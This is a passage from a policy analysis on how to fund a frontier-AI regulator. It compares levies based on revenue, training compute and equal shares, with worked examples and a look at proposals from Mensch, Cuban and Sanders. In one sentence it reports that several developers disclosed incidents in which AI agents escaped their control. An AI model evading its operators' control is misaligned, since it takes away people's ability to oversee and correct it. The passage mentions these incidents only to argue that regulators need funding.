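The reported totals are uncertain too. OpenAI told investors in November that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, not $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic would split $100 million if they were the only payers.

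| Figures used ($ billion) | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's bill ($ million) | Anthropic's bill ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates reported in September | 70 | 65 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Later figures for the end of September | 50 | 71 | 41.3 | 58.7 |
| Revenue from July to September | 10 | 17 | 37.1 | 62.9 |

Using the later run rates moves more than $10 million from one company's bill to the other's. A levy should use audited revenue from a completed year. That is easier for Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, than for OpenAI, which has delayed a listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. But a law can require private companies to submit audited figures too.

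Last year's revenue may be badly out of date when a market is growing this fast. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its 2024 revenue would have been below New York's $500 million threshold.

With growth like this, a fixed rate would also raise too much money. Suppose a legislature had set a rate of about 1.1% to raise $50 million from Anthropic's 2025 revenue. On revenue of $81 billion, the same rate would raise about $880 million. The regulator could not sensibly spend that much, so it would face the same political risks as the Ferry Safety Office in a boom.

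Profit would be a worse base. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, which arose mostly because the company's rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Under a cap based on net profit, like the EU's for large platforms, Anthropic would have paid nothing for that period, even though it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion when this charge and some others are excluded.

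### What happens to a compute fee when compute grows fivefold

On the invented industry total of 2 × 10^27 operations, the fee that raises $100 million is:

$100 million ÷ (2 × 10^27 ÷ 10^26) = $5 million per 10^26 operations

The training compute behind the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The table applies that rate to the whole industry, assuming the regulator still needs $100 million a year.

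| Year | Industry total (operations) | Income from a fixed fee of $5 million | Fee per 10^26 under cost recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^27 | $100 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 1 × 10^28 | $500 million | $1 million |
| 3 | 5 × 10^28 | $2.5 billion | $200,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^29 | $12.5 billion | $40,000 |

By the fourth year, the fixed fee would raise 125 times what the regulator needs. Legislators would have to reset it long before then, and companies could use every reset to argue for a smaller regulator as well as a lower fee.

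Cost recovery keeps the regulator's income at $100 million but shifts more of the bill to the companies whose computing use grows fastest. If the chatbot company still used 6 × 10^26 operations in the second year, its bill would fall from $30 million to $6 million, and its competitors would pay the $24 million difference.

Writing the expected growth into the law would be risky too. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. At fivefold growth a year, they would have used about 56 times as much. Compute grew fastest in the largest models, which were not always the best. If a law had charged only for leading models and cut its fee per unit of compute by four-fifths every year, the regulator would have ended up with about 5% of the income it expected.

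### GPT-5 and the problem of counting

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its first stage of training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At a levy of $5 million per 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have owed about $50 million for that stage alone. A regulator that had budgeted for that sum would have had a large shortfall.

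The drop came from new post-training methods. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of data (pre-training), then improve it with further training (post-training). The new methods let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training matches the results of spending $200 million and $2 million with the older methods. A compute fee on the training run would fall by about 89% for an equally capable model.

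OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development seems to have risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although these are rough estimates based on press reports. Most of its 2024 compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A fee on final runs would therefore miss most of the computing that produced the models.

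Charging for experiments as well would solve that problem but require more detailed records. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know whether they were used for an experiment, a training run or a chatbot. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud bills that a regulator could check.

Some computing is hard to assign even with perfect records. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 operations and uses its output to train a small one with 1 × 10^26. A developer that releases only the small model might owe $5 million or $45 million, depending on whether the large model's training counts. Epoch AI raises the same question about synthetic data, which is training material that another model generated.

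The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources among the things a verification system could check. But it describes such a system as something governments still need to develop, so a levy that depended on one would be premature.

An easier alternative is to base the levy on what a company spends on compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, while its revenue grew 14-fold. Spending would therefore have been a steadier base than revenue, and an auditor can check it against invoices. It would also include the computing that customers use, which a training fee leaves out.

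Still, this measure is affected by whether a company rents or buys its computing power. Anthropic has mostly rented capacity and is starting to buy some of its own chips, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If a levy counted rent but not purchases, a developer could lower its bill by buying chips. To prevent this, the law would need to spread the cost of purchased chips over their working life.

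### Does training compute track risk?

More compute tends to make models more capable, and more capable models can be more dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* considers compute thresholds one of the best options currently available for finding models that may need closer scrutiny. But a levy based on compute requires much more precise measurement than a threshold does. If a training run is far above the threshold and the developer underreports its compute by 20%, the law still covers the model, but the levy on that run falls by a fifth.

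GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, yet OpenAI would probably have paid less for it under a compute fee. So a smaller training run can need at least as much testing, though this doesn't mean GPT-5 was more dangerous.

Many risks also depend on what happens after training. A developer would pay the same training fee for a model it never released as for one that millions of people used. In 2026, several developers disclosed security incidents in which AI agents escaped their control, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes. Investigating such an incident takes work however many operations it took to train the model.

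The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues for regulating the developer as a whole because some risks depend on things other than a model's properties, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. If a regulator oversees the whole company, charging the company makes more sense than charging for each training run.

The best argument for equal shares is that a regulator has to read every developer's safety plan, and a plan from a company with $2 billion in revenue may take as long to review as one from a company with $90 billion. But incident reports, legal disputes and complaints probably increase with the size of the business. Weighted shares roughly reflect this, without an argument over every dollar of revenue or every computing operation.

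The disadvantage of broad weights is that a company's bill jumps when it crosses a boundary. In the example above, the laboratory's bill would rise from $10 million to $25 million if its revenue passed $5 billion, because all four companies would then have the same weight. More bands would make each jump smaller but give companies more boundaries to dispute.

### When only a few companies pay

Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A law this narrow spares small firms but makes the regulator vulnerable to losing one large payer.

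If the coding company stopped paying, a fixed revenue rate would raise $35 million less, and a fixed compute fee $20 million less. Under cost recovery, the other three companies would make up the shortfall. The chatbot company's bill would rise from $45 million to $69 million if the regulator split the cost in proportion to revenue, and from $30 million to $37.5 million if it used compute. With equal shares, each of the three would pay $33 million.

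A company is unlikely to leave a large market to avoid a levy of 0.05% of its revenue. Mergers are a more realistic concern, at least when companies pay equal shares. If the chatbot and coding companies merged, their combined bill would drop from $50 million to $33 million, although the regulator might have nearly as much to inspect. A charge based on revenue or computing power does not give merging companies this discount.

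A legal dispute could be more urgent, because if the chatbot company withheld $45 million while its lawyers fought the bill, the regulator would lose nearly half its income for the year. The law should make companies pay first and seek a refund later. The EU has far more payers, but Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that in 2025 Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024. That is nearly a fifth of what the Commission charged that year.

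The regulator also needs a reserve at least as large as the largest single levy bill. Three months of spending would be only $25 million here, which would not replace the chatbot company's payment. A public loan could serve the same purpose if the law guaranteed it, but a minister who could refuse the loan would gain another way to put pressure on the regulator.

A fixed-rate levy on revenue also creates a bad incentive when there are so few payers. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. If a regulator stopped all the coding company's sales for three months, the regulator would lose almost $9 million at a fixed 0.05% rate. Under cost recovery, it would not lose money for using its strongest power.

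### Mixed businesses, foreign developers and open models

The search group's bill depends heavily on what counts as AI revenue. Suppose it also earns $362 billion from other products, for a total of $400 billion. It would pay $71 million of the $100 million under a levy on total revenue, compared with $19 million under a levy on AI revenue. But a levy on AI revenue would require the group's accountants to decide how much of the revenue from an advertisement next to an AI-written search result counts.

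Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 counts only AI revenue, whereas New York's law counts all revenue. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer of very large models falls under the framework if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual research spending on AI is above $1 billion. The spending test would also cover a developer that hides its AI revenue inside another product. For both tests, someone must still check how a company divides its accounts between AI and its other business.

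A foreign developer that sells subscriptions in the country is fairly easy to charge, since the regulator can make payment a condition of doing business there. A foreign laboratory that puts its model online for anyone to download is harder to charge because it may have no local office, customers or bank account.

Domestic developers of open models are easier to reach. They may earn little, but they can create a lot of work for a regulator, because users can modify a downloaded model and its developer can't recall it. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year. A revenue charge would leave other companies to pay for most of this work. A training fee would collect more, but only once, because nobody can reliably count later use of the model.

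The revenue base could also shrink if customers switch to open models. A Capgemini study found that 59% of executives at large companies planned to use such models more over the next year, Khaleej Times reported. Counting the revenue of companies that host open models would recover some of the base, and would also make those companies pay for the supervision of models they did not build.

### When states and countries charge for the same work

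California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Connecticut has narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Only New York charges a levy so far. If the other three states adopted one and each state's office cost $6 million a year, developers would pay $24 million a year for four offices that review many of the same documents.

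Fixed-rate levies would add up faster across countries than cost-recovery levies. If four governments each charged 0.07% of worldwide revenue, a developer would pay 0.28% in total, even if the governments shared much of their work. Under cost recovery, each government can divide its office's costs among developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue, and it collects no more than those costs.

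A credit could prevent double payment, but someone has to cover it. If the chatbot company owed $45 million to a national body and $2 million to New York, it could subtract the $2 million from the national bill. The national body would then be $2 million short unless it charged others more or left that part of the work to New York. It would be simpler for one office to review the common documents and for the others to charge only for extra work.

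### A levy that combines the three

The three designs work better together. A compute threshold can identify which developers the law covers, with a spending test to catch those that have few sales. The regulator can then recover its costs through a minimum charge for each developer plus a share based on AI revenue. With a $5 million minimum, the four developers would pay:

- Chatbot company: $5 million + 45% of $80 million = $41 million
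- Coding company: $5 million + 35% of $80 million = $33 million
- Search and advertising group: $5 million + 19% of $80 million = $20.2 million
- Open-model laboratory: $5 million + 1% of $80 million = $5.8 million

The laboratory pays something towards its own supervision but much less than an equal share. Most of the money comes from the companies that can best afford it. The minimum would need to be lower if the law covered much smaller firms.

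Legislators should define AI revenue and covered developers in the law before anyone invoices developers. Even then, the formula protects only how the cost is divided, not the $100 million total.

### Taxes for culture, the public purse or a slower pace

Several proposals would charge AI companies for reasons other than the cost of regulating them. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, wants a revenue-based levy on all commercial providers operating in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. In return, developers would get protection from legal claims over training on material accessible online.

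This makes Mensch's levy more like a payment for legal certainty than for supervision. It would not pay individual creators, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to compensate them. A safety levy could use the same revenue figures, but the law should keep the two funds separate. Otherwise, artists and inspectors would compete for the same money, and the regulator would again depend on politicians' priorities.

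The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a US tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to Digital Today, he expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, money that could reduce the federal debt or help workers whose jobs AI affects. Raising $100 million a year would require a tax of no more than half a cent per million tokens.

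Tokens are a plausible base for a levy because they measure use, and commercial providers already count them to bill customers. They are a poor measure of danger, since a long translation can use more tokens than a request for help with a cyberattack. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that Cuban's tax would push customers towards foreign models and require the government to track all AI use. The tracking objection seems overstated, because Cuban would exempt open-source models and models running on personal devices. That exemption would also give customers a reason to switch to untaxed models, though a very weak one if the tax were half a cent.

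Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take far more from AI companies than a $100 million annual levy. Companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts would make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity to a fund that could pay Americans a yearly dividend, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so half its equity would be worth about $750 billion, or 7,500 years of the levy.

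The bill requires mixed businesses to separate their AI operations within 90 days, with no shared directors or officers. That may be worth considering when half a company's equity is at stake, but it would be far out of proportion to a levy of 0.07%. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. His concern is a good reason not to fund a regulator from shares in the companies it oversees. Suspending a dangerous model could reduce both the value of the public's shares and the yearly payment to every voter.

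Other proposals are meant to change how much AI companies build. *Data taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing the data used in training to slow progress towards human-level AI, with some of the proceeds going to safety research. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests tradable permits for computing power, weighted by risk. Permit auctions could help pay for infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies.

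A tax meant to change companies' decisions, such as a tax on data, has to be high enough to do so, whereas a levy to fund a regulator only has to cover the regulator's costs. Such a tax also raises less money if it works. A regulator that relied on a data tax would lose income as companies used less data, even if it had just as many models to inspect.

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, both at the University of Alabama, propose tax credits for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and public research funded by those penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The credits could encourage safety work that a levy would not, because a developer pays the same levy whether it spends heavily on safety or does the minimum.

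But the penalties would be a poor source of income for a regulator, for the same reasons that fines are. The credits would cost the government money and give companies a reason to label ordinary product testing as safety research. Someone with technical knowledge would have to check those claims and decide which products were safe enough for a customer credit. Tax officials are poorly suited to that, so the plan would probably need a well-staffed AI safety body before it could work.
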